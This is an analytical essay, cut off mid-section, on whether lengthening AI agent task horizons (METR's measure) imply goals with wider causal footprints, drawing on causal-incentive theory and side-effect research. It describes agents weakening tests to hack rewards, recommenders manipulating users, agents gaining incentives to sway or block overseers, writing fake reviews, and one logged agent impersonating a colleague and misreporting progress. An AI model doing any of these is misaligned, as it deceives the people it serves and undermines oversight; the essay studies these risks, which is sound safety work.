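# Whether growth in AI agent task length implies wider causal footprints

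## How AI task length is measured, and the inference drawn from it

An AI agent combines a language model, a program that generates text and code, with software called a scaffold that lets the model act. The scaffold gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and runs a loop in which the model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Developers first train the model to predict text, then train it further by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task, a training process scores the attempt, and the process adjusts the model so that behaviour like the better-scoring attempts becomes more likely. The score is called the reward, and the stretch of activity it covers is called an episode. A reward is verifiable when a program can compute it by checking the work, for example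 by running tests on code.

In 2023 the best AI agents could do small pieces of a programmer's work. By early 2026 they could complete, about half the time, software tasks that would take a programmer more than a working day. The best-known measure of this change is the time horizon, from the non-profit research group METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time on a given set of tasks, with length measured by how long a skilled human would take. The time horizon of the best agents has been doubling every few months.

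Some people infer from the growth in task length that agents will come to pursue goals with larger causal footprints. A goal's causal footprint is the set of facts about the world that, if changed, would alter whether the agent achieves it. Winning an election has a far larger footprint than sorting a list. Whether the inference holds depends a good deal on what METR's number measures.

### Timing people, then running agents

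*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method using 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps from a programmer's day that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Of the rest, seven are machine learning research problems rated at eight hours each, and the others are software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. One of the shortest tasks is to pick the shell script out of four file names (three seconds). Longer ones include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes). One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing stock trades run about thirty times faster while keeping all its functions intact. A program scores every task automatically.

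METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempt the tasks. They had about five years of experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human task time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would the ordinary mean. METR leaves out failed attempts, which were common on the longer tasks, where people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. For 21 tasks with no timed attempts, the researchers used their own estimates.

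Agents then attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. METR now uses six runs, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as it measures new models. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. METR counts every run as a success or a failure, and for tasks with graded scores it sets the pass mark at the level of human performance. Reviewers also look for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended work, and decide whether to rescore them.

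### From success rates to hours

Agents succeed less often as human task time grows. To turn this pattern into one number, METR fits a logistic curve for each agent:

P(success) = σ( β × (log₂ h − log₂ t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the human task time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls each time t doubles. The fit uses the h and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% point. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two changes the bracket by the same amount as going from ten hours to twenty.

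If, for illustration, β is 0.6 and h is 12 hours, a 24-hour task is one doubling above the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is σ(−0.6), or about 35%. The 80% horizon is where σ(x) = 0.8, which gives x = ln 4, or about 1.39. Each halving of the task length adds 0.6 to x, so the agent needs 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 halvings, and 12 hours halved 2.3 times is about 2.4 hours. With this slope, an agent with a 12-hour horizon can therefore do a 2.4-hour task about four times out of five. The slope is invented but realistic enough, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

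The two figures are not fully independent, as Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, explains in a January 2026 METR note on the method's limits. The curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom cannot move separately. If a new model starts to succeed at some very long tasks, the fitted curve may become flatter, which can lower the 80% point even though the model has not got worse at any task. Extrapolating the curve to higher success rates makes this problem worse. In the example above, the 99% horizon would be about three and a half minutes, but a number obtained that way is unreliable. Kwa estimates that measuring the 99% horizon properly would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

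### The series and its doubling time

In January 2026 METR released a revised suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, up from 14, and METR used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
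|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The time horizon grew by a factor of about 200 between the first row and the last, or between seven and eight doublings in just under three years. (On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, so the January values differ somewhat from those now on its page.) The pace surprised people close to the work. In mid-January, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. A few weeks later, Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours.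 On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a warning, still displayed, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, fits a straight line through the points, and calculates the doubling time from the slope. The result depends on the starting year. In the original paper, it was 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240. In the January release, it is 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

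Some of that apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the older suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. When METR changed the tasks, its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so trace a slightly different trend. The doubling time therefore depends on the task suite as well as the models.

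METR published its next large revision on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on work relevant to AI research, and the rest of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the first suite, along with more open-ended ones. The summary reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. It gives the earlier plot's doubling time as four months, which is close to METR's figure since 2023 and much shorter than the seven months in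 the original paper.

### How far to trust the numbers

The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the lower end. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR computes such intervals by bootstrapping: it redraws task families, tasks and runs at random from its own data thousands of times and measures how much the horizon changes. A horizon is easy to estimate when an agent passes the short tasks and fails the long ones. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so little was left to set an upper bound on its horizon.

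METR is also least certain about the lengths of the long tasks. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. Kwa reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that if those estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Most of these measurement problems affect the growth rate less than the individual horizons. If METR chose tasks that are unusually easy for machines, every model's horizon would be too long, but the trend line would shift upwards without changing its slope much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more. Accounting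 for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope could still be wrong if METR's stronger contractors took on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), by two statisticians at Berkeley, is the most thorough statistical re-analysis of METR's data so far. METR's fit assumes that a task gets harder for an AI by the same amount each time its human task time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead let difficulty follow a flexible rising curve as human time increases. They applied item-response theory to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. This method, used for standardised exams, estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from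 one table of right and wrong answers.

The curve came out close to straight over most of its range, with a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks within that stretch are about equally hard for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart displays both as the same tenfold jump. To check that they were not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on families of tasks they had held back. Their statistical models' point estimates beat a strengthened version of METR's method on all twelve measures. Most of the gain was for AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the flat stretch matters more for reading the early part of the chart than for the latest models.

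They do not dispute the exponential growth. Their direct estimates of each model's ability, once rescaled, almost coincide with METR's published horizons, and they suggest that METR may have been measuring ability quite well but calling it something slightly different. However, they also note that the relation between human time and difficulty may not stay straight for tasks longer than 30 hours, the limit of the data. It may flatten again or become steeper, which makes the trend harder to extrapolate.

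The fitted curve supports only modest conclusions about how models fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and uses a logistic curve for convenience, without claiming that it describes how a model's reasoning breaks down as problems get harder. A quite different curve, in which success decays exponentially with human time, ranks the models almost identically. The full title of *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) claims that repeated runs can identify an agent's hazard, meaning its risk of going wrong at each point in a task, but time-horizon curves cannot.

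In METR's data, an agent's repeated runs on a task usually all succeed or all fail. GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find that across the whole data set, an agent's runs on a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, while METR's model with independent runs would predict about 60%. A good part of the 50% success rate at an agent's horizon therefore reflects which tasks the agent can do, rather than an even chance of success on each one, and human task time is only a rough guide to which tasks those are.

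### What METR says it has measured

An agent's time horizon is the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% chance of success, where "serial" means that each step builds on the one before. Kwa's list of misunderstandings begins with the idea that it measures how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon might never run for longer than an hour or two. METR also doesn't count repetition as length. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

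METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. The people it times have no more background on a task than the agents do, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project would need less time, sometimes much less. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times. Converting a time horizon into a share of an experienced employee's week therefore requires adjusting for that gap.

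Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. In METR's follow-up study, they were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models process images poorly. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes. On a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's pay and how often a model completed it. Pay should roughly track hours of work, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

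Automatically scored tasks can also overstate how well agents do real work, because developers can train on any task that a program can grade. Kwa points out that they do so extensively. To avoid any overstatement, METR would in effect have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do. Kwa considers this hard, and he seems to be right. Agents also do worse on the messier tasks in METR's suite, although Kwa and colleagues found that they were improving on those tasks at a similar rate.

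In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes the common objection that a 50% pass rate is a low bar and that a chart built on it doesn't address reliable performance at all. He is right about the level of performance, as the worked example above shows, but the objection has less force against the trend. In the original paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. This agreement is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve and Kwa admits that the 80% figure was something of an afterthought.

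Kwa still defends two claims, which are narrower than what people often quote him for. He holds that horizons let one infer a rate of improvement on software and research tasks, and that a straight extrapolation of the long-run trend reaches a month of human work (167 hours) in about 2030. He is wary of going further because every task in the suite is self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could mean that a model could replace someone on a three-year project with a manager giving the usual feedback, or that it could do the whole job unaided. On Kwa's account, neither reading is the right one, because METR has no tasks in which an agent deals with a person over several turns. This limit bears directly on causal footprints, since the measure includes no colleagues, customers or competitors, and extrapolating it to three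 years does not add them.

### The inference in five premises

Spelled out, the argument from longer tasks to wider footprints needs five premises.

1. The length of task that agents can complete is rising and will go on rising.
2. Longer tasks depend on more of the world.
3. Gains on closed tasks, whose success is settled inside a bounded workspace and judged from the finished work itself, carry over to tasks that depend on more of the world.
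4. Systems that do such tasks well acquire goals with the same dependence.
5. Buyers will reward such systems, so developers will build them.

The conclusion is that AI agents' goals will have increasingly large causal footprints. If true, this matters for safety because an agent whose goal depended on what customers, rivals or officials did would benefit from influencing them, and perhaps from stopping anyone who tried to correct it. The argument may fail because METR has measured only the first premise, on tasks it chose partly for being self-contained, and any of the other four premises could be false even if measured task length keeps growing.

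The first premise, that the tasks AI agents can complete are getting longer, is reasonably well supported. It is debatable whether task length doubles every 89 days or every 196, and the relation between human time and difficulty could change for tasks above 30 hours, but none of the re-analyses overturns the finding of growth.

The second premise seems obvious because it fits the long tasks that people do. Somebody who spends a year on one thing is usually running a campaign, launching a product or building a house, and these projects can fail because of events far from where that person works. The link between length and footprint is much weaker in METR's suite. One of its one-minute tasks sends the agent to Wikipedia to look up a fact, while the eight-hour task of speeding up the trading program can succeed or fail entirely on the machine where the program runs. Longer tasks might therefore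 just involve more steps in the same limited setting. If that is the only way in which tasks get longer, horizons could reach a year without footprints getting any wider.

The direct evidence on the third premise is mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because computers can easily verify answers. It cautions that progress on other work may not have sped up in the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on internal research tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. These gains are large, but the success rates are still low for systems whose benchmark horizons suggest they should find such tasks easy. Naam (2026), in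 *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success the horizon inferred from benchmarks is 33 times the one OpenAI observed in its own work, though he derives the benchmark figure from a broader capability index and not from METR's own runs.

The fourth premise moves from what a system can do to what it is trying to bring about, but a time horizon contains no information about a system's aims. An agent that cares only about passing the test in front of it could have the same record of successes as one that wants its software to dominate the market, and a rise in the success rate would not distinguish them. This step therefore needs separate support, either from how training shapes goals or from what an agent must be like to do long tasks well.

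The fifth premise is about markets. People hire others both for long work like a report, which the client accepts on delivery, and for long work like a sales campaign, which succeeds only if the sales come in. It is an open question how demand for agents will divide between the two. The answer could matter even if the fourth premise is not true of competent systems in general, since a company can set out to train an agent on sales figures if someone will pay for the result.

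## What a goal's causal footprint is

Every premise after the first is about how much of the world a task or goal depends on. To check these premises, we need a rule for deciding whether a fact belongs to a goal's footprint. Causal modelling provides most of that rule.

A causal model is a list of variables, such as a product's price or whether a server is running, with a rule for how each one depends on others. Intervening on a variable means setting it to a chosen value while leaving the rules for all the other variables alone. A variable X belongs to a goal's causal footprint if, in some circumstances that could arise once the agent has started, setting X to one value rather than another changes whether the agent achieves the goal. In symbols, there must be two values x and x′, and some circumstances ε with non-zero probability, such that

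G(x, ε) ≠ G(x′, ε)

where G is 1 if the agent achieves the goal and 0 if it fails, and ε covers everything that the model leaves to chance.

Defining the footprint by intervention excludes facts that only correlate with success. An ice cream van sells more on days when more people wear sunglasses, but handing out sunglasses would not increase its sales. The clause about circumstances includes facts whose effect a backup can mask. If a shop runs two servers and either can handle all the traffic, switching one off changes nothing while the other works. Both still belong in the footprint, because switching one off would matter if the other were down. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) includes a definition of an actual cause that likewise applies the test "but for this, would that have happened?" in suitable alternative circumstances.

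The definition also allows the agent to respond to the change, so a supplier's price rise makes a difference only when the agent can't switch to another supplier in time. It counts only facts from the agent's start onwards, because otherwise the footprint would include ever more remote causes, such as the schooling of the grandparents of a shop's customers.

### Facts the agent can also influence

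Much of what a goal depends on is outside the agent's control. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to analyse what an agent might try to change. Each diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one for its utility (the score it tries to raise) and others for the rest of the model. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second, and arrows into the decision show what the agent observes before it chooses.

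Their closest concept to the footprint is value of control. A variable has it if the agent could expect a higher score by setting that variable as well as choosing its own action. This is possible in a diagram if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the variable to the utility after deleting any observation that an optimal agent can ignore. The footprint can be a little wider in a particular case. For example, if the shop's server is already running, the agent gains nothing by controlling it, but switching it off would still ruin sales.

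An early paper in the same line of work, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), has nearly the same concept under the name "intervention incentive". *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objected that the concept included events the agent cannot feasibly bring about, and so overstated the incentives that shape the agent's behaviour. That objection is fair for a theory of incentives, but a footprint should include such events, since a goal can depend on the weather whether or not anyone can change it.

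A control incentive over X requires a directed path, a chain of arrows that all point forwards, from the decision through X to the utility:

decision → … → X → … → utility

Everitt and colleagues prove that some choice of numbers for the diagram gives the agent a control incentive over X if and only if the path exists. They call this an "instrumental" control incentive because controlling X is a means of raising the score.

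The underlying definition compares two expected scores. Suppose a shop agent is scored on sales, and its best plan is to email 10,000 past customers. The first score is its expected sales under that plan. The second is its expected sales if the email had its other effects but visitor numbers were what they would have been without it. If the two differ, the email affects sales at least partly through visitor numbers, and the agent has a control incentive over them.

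One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. The user's original opinions affect the clicks, so they have value of control, but the system cannot change them because they came before its recommendations. It can change the user's later opinions through the posts it recommends, and those opinions affect clicks too. The system may therefore have an incentive to manipulate the user, for instance with posts that stir up strong emotions and make clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the system on the clicks that a separately trained model of the original user predicts. This changes only the scoring, but it narrows the footprint because the user's changed opinions no longer affect the score.

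The path condition shows where an incentive could exist but cannot compare the strengths of two incentives, as the paper acknowledges. Applying it also requires knowing the causal relationships beforehand. The definition assumes an agent that chooses optimally, which no current system quite does.

### Forty tests and a web shop

Take an agent whose goal is to make 40 fixed tests pass on a piece of software. The main chain in its diagram is short:

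starting code → agent's patch → finished code → all 40 tests pass

The last node also has arrows from the test files, the versions of the installed libraries and the time limit on each test, all of which belong to the footprint. If the agent can't alter them, its decision affects success only through the code it writes. If it has permission to edit the test files, its decision can also affect the result through them. The agent may then have an incentive to weaken the tests, which is one way reward hacks come about, and this can happen even when the footprint is narrow.

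The software might later run in a million homes. The patch would affect those homes, but nothing that happens in them affects the results of the 40 tests, so they lie outside the footprint.

Now take an agent whose goal is to raise a web shop's sales next month. Its main chain is

prices, pages and advertising → visitors → orders → next month's sales

and many more things feed into orders: the weather, shoppers' wages, rivals' prices, the shop's reviews, the courier company, the search engine's ranking. Nothing the agent does will change the weather. But rivals may respond when it cuts a price, which creates a path from its decision through their prices to its own sales. Reviews lie on a path as well, and the diagram looks the same whether the agent improves them with better service or by writing fake ones.

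The shop's owner is also in the footprint. An owner who loses confidence in the agent may take away its advertising budget in the second week, so the agent may have a control incentive over the owner's opinion of it. The coding agent's smaller footprint also includes anyone who could stop it halfway through, since that would prevent the tests from passing. But the coding agent depends on that person for only an hour or so and may have no way to communicate with them, whereas the shop agent depends on its owner for a month and probably sends weekly reports.

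### Reach, access and difficulty

An agent's reach is the part of the world that its actions change, which is not the same as its goal's footprint. In a causal diagram, the footprint is everything upstream of success, and the reach is everything downstream of the agent's decision. The agent can have a control incentive only over facts in both, such as rivals' prices. The weather is in the shop's footprint but outside the agent's reach, while the homes that run the patched software are within the agent's reach but outside the goal's footprint.

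Researchers have tried harder to measure reach, mainly to stop agents from causing damage on the way to a goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that must cross a room quickly with a vase in its path. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for the difference between the current state of the world, s, and a baseline state, s′. Their measure of that difference, relative reachability, is

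d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max( R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0 )

The sum runs over every possible state z in the set S, and R(s; z) is how easily the agent can get from s to z. The penalty is therefore the average amount by which states become harder to reach. With two vases and nothing else to vary, there are four states. Breaking one vase puts two of them permanently out of reach, which gives a penalty of 0.5 if we ignore how quickly states can be reached. Breaking both puts three out of reach and gives 0.75. An older measure, which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

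*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced a method that measures an agent's impact in terms of goals instead of states. Attainable utility preservation penalizes the agent for changing how well it could do on a set of other reward functions. These functions don't have to resemble anything people want, since randomly generated ones also produced cautious behaviour in small grid worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later found that a single random reward function was enough to avoid many side effects in larger worlds built on Conway's Game of Life.

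Neither measure of difference includes the agent's goal, which enters through the separate task reward. An agent with a tiny footprint could therefore receive a high penalty for breaking many vases.

A poorly designed penalty for side effects can widen an agent's footprint. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal square. If the penalty's baseline is the room's starting state, the penalty rises when the person eats the sushi, so the agent has a reason to push the dish off the belt. It would have no reason to do this without the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its latest step. The person eats the sushi in both cases, so the meal no longer affects the penalty.

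An agent's access, meaning its tools and permissions, is also distinct from its goal's causal footprint. An agent with full administrator rights on a machine has wide access, but if its goal is to sort a list, that goal has a narrow footprint. A campaign adviser that can only send text to one candidate has narrow access, but its goal of winning the election depends on millions of people.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) provides some data on how loosely access, footprint and reach are related. It tests eleven models on 201 office tasks with the same email, calendar and ticket tools. A program checks separately whether the agent achieved the requested result and whether the user had authorized every change it made. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. The ticket doesn't affect whether the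 customer gets a reply, so it is outside the request's footprint. The agent has access to the ticket, but it falls within the agent's reach only because the agent chose to write to it.

Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counts any change made before a clarifying question as a violation. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. With identical tools, the overall rate ranged from 5.5% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, so an agent's access alone is a poor guide to what it will change.

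Of the things a goal's causal footprint can be confused with, difficulty matters most here, because human task time roughly measures it. A task can be hard because it depends on many things outside the agent's control, or because it requires a long chain of exact reasoning done in isolation.

### Cases that strain the definition

Searching for a mathematical proof can require hard reasoning and still have a small causal footprint. If the agent succeeds when a proof-checking program accepts its proof of a given statement, the footprint contains the statement, the checker, the agent's computer and whoever could switch it off. Success also depends on whether the statement is true, but nobody can change that, so it isn't a variable. A search that would take a mathematician ten years has much the same footprint as one that would take an afternoon, except that the power has longer to fail and the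 agent might use outside resources, such as rented computers, as means. If success instead required mathematicians to accept the proof, the footprint would also include referees and their opinions, even though the mathematics would be the same.

A weather forecaster has a wide footprint but almost no control. Whether its prediction of tomorrow's rainfall is right depends on air pressure and sea temperature over a vast area. Strictly speaking, the forecast can physically affect the weather. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that even lifting a finger can eventually alter the weather, and through it who is born. But the forecaster can't predict such effects, so they don't change its expected score, which is what the definition of a control incentive uses. Traffic is different because drivers read forecasts and change their routes. A traffic forecaster scored on accuracy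 could gain by steering drivers towards the roads where it predicted a jam.

In a correspondence chess match, two players send each other moves over several months. The opponent's moves depend partly on their health, their free time and whether they consult a chess program. Each of these could change the result, so all of them belong to the footprint, and an agent with email could affect some of them by means unrelated to chess. In a causal model with variables only for moves and clocks, the footprint would be small despite the length of the match, and the agent could influence its opponent only through ordinary play. That model would leave out the incentives that a tournament organizer should worry about.

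Finally, suppose an agent places one order to buy 100 shares in a large company, with the goal that they will be worth more in a month. Placing the order takes a person less than a minute. Whether the goal is met depends on the company's results, interest rates, the news and the decisions of everyone else who trades the shares. The order is too small to move the price noticeably, so the agent has almost no control incentive over the market unless it can also do something like publish a rumour about the company.

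The second premise is false as a strict rule, because the proof search has a narrow footprint despite amounting to ten years of human work, and the share order has a very wide one despite taking only a minute. The premise could still hold as a tendency, partly because more outside events can matter when a goal is judged after a longer delay.

### Putting a number on width

There seems to be no standard measure of a footprint's width, and the idea appears in the literature far more often than the term. In research on business processes, Van Dongen, Dijkman and Mendling use "causal footprint" to mean an abstract summary of a process model's behaviour, which lets them compare models written in different notations. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) comes closer to AI agents, but it uses the term for the total downstream consequences of an agent's interventions, which is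 reach rather than width. It does separate out the part relevant to the agent's goal.

Measures of goal-directedness don't measure a goal's causal footprint. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures the extent to which a system can be seen as optimising a goal, so a system could score highly for single-mindedly sorting lists. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) warns that behaviour may not show whether a system has a goal or merely could achieve it. We can work out the footprint of a written goal, but that doesn't establish which goal a system has.

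Counting the variables in a footprint gives a size that depends on the model, since "the rival's prices" can be one variable or 500, one for each product. This problem is worse for measures of reach. Naiff and Goel note that every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, and that a slight push to the Earth's balance could eventually displace far more mass than killing everyone on it. One proposal they review is to fix a list of perhaps billions of features in advance, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, but someone still has to decide which features matter. For a footprint, the goal partly determines which ones do, because anything that cannot affect success gets no weight.

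This suggests weighting each variable by how much it moves the chance of success. Suppose the shop agent has a 60% chance of reaching its sales target, and consider three independent events, with invented numbers:

| Event | Probability | Success if it happens | Success if it doesn't | Swing | Average shift from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival cuts its prices | 1 in 3 | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 13 points |
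| Couriers go on strike | 1 in 50 | 11% | 61% | 50 points | 2 points |
| A meteorite hits the warehouse | almost 0 | 0% | 60% | 60 points | almost 0 |

The swing is the difference the event would make. The average shift also accounts for how likely the event is. For the rival, it combines a 20-point drop a third of the time with a 10-point rise otherwise, averaging about 13 points. Swing alone would rank the meteorite first in the shop's footprint, but the average shift ranks the rival first, which seems right for describing what the goal depends on in practice. The swing can matter more for predicting what an agent might do, because an agent that could start a courier strike at a competitor would care about the strike's effect, however rarely strikes happen by themselves.

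Weights also make the measure less sensitive to how finely the variables are divided. If the rival sells ten products and each price cut lowers the shop agent's chance of success by three percentage points, listing the products separately raises the number of variables from one to ten, but the total effect is still 30 points.

This works only when effects add up. Suppose the shop has two payment companies and either can process every order. Losing one makes no difference while the other works, so their separate swings add up to zero, although losing both would remove the full 60 points. If every order needs both companies, each has a swing of 60 and the total is 120. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, gives each company 30 points in both cases. But the total for any goal then equals the difference between everything going right and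 everything going wrong. That is 100 points for almost any goal, so sorting a list and winning an election would differ only in how those points are distributed.

One could therefore treat everything outside the workspace as a single block, keep the agent's behaviour the same, let outside events unfold twice, and find how often the two verdicts differ. If the chance of success is p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For the shop, this is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. For fixed tests that pass 99.9% of the time on the same code, it is about 0.2%. The result doesn't depend on how finely one describes the outside world. However, a bet on a coin toss scores 50%, slightly more than the shop, while an election that a candidate is almost certain to win scores close to zero. The number measures how exposed a goal is to outside events, but not how many people or places those events involve.

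Two footprints can be compared without measuring them when one contains the other. For example, the goal for the shop's new checkout page could be that it works or that it raises sales. Nearly everything that could stop the page from working could also stop it from raising sales, and sales also depend on shoppers, rivals and couriers, so the sales goal has the wider footprint at any level of detail. This method can compare two ways of judging the same piece of work, but it can't rank unrelated goals, such as an election in Peru and a product launch in Taiwan.

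## Long closed tasks and long tasks judged by their outcome

A web developer takes about the same time to build a checkout page whether the shop's owner is paying for a page that works or for one that raises sales. The owner can test whether the page works the same afternoon, but needs a month of figures to see whether it raises sales. People call a task long because of the time spent working or the time spent waiting for the outcome, and it is much more plausible that longer tasks have wider causal footprints when the waiting makes them long.

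### Four kinds of length

Task length can mean at least four things. Human task time, in which time horizons are measured, is how long the task takes a person. The number of steps is how many actions the task takes. Running time is how long the agent works by the clock. Delay to judgment is the time between an agent's action and when a person or program assesses success.

Research on "long-horizon" agents mostly measures a task's length in steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers and defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions between the starting state and completion. It distinguishes horizon from long context, the amount of text a model can process at once, and from long-term memory, whether a system keeps information between steps or sessions. The three vary independently. For instance, a model that can read only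 a little text at a time can still complete a task of many steps if the scaffold keeps summarizing what has happened so far.

A raw count of steps also includes an agent's mistakes. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore use the smallest number of effective actions an optimal agent would need to finish the task, which they call the intrinsic horizon. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight, starting with a search and ending at the checkout. The intrinsic horizon is still eight if an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one of them.

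Wang, Bai and colleagues make tasks longer in two ways, one of which is to join several independent tasks together. The combined task's horizon is the sum of the separate tasks' horizons, plus any extra steps for switching between tasks. METR does not add separate tasks together, so the same bundle of work can be long in one part of the literature and short in another. Wang, Bai and colleagues also complain that the field defines horizon inconsistently.

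In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a run that was long only because it went wrong. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, copy the code and start a server. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues conclude that no single count defines a long task, and they call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from errors over repeated interactions.

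All these definitions describe the work but not the delay before its outcome is judged, so an agent can be good at "long-horizon" tasks in any of these senses without ever having had to wait for a result.

### The argument from delay

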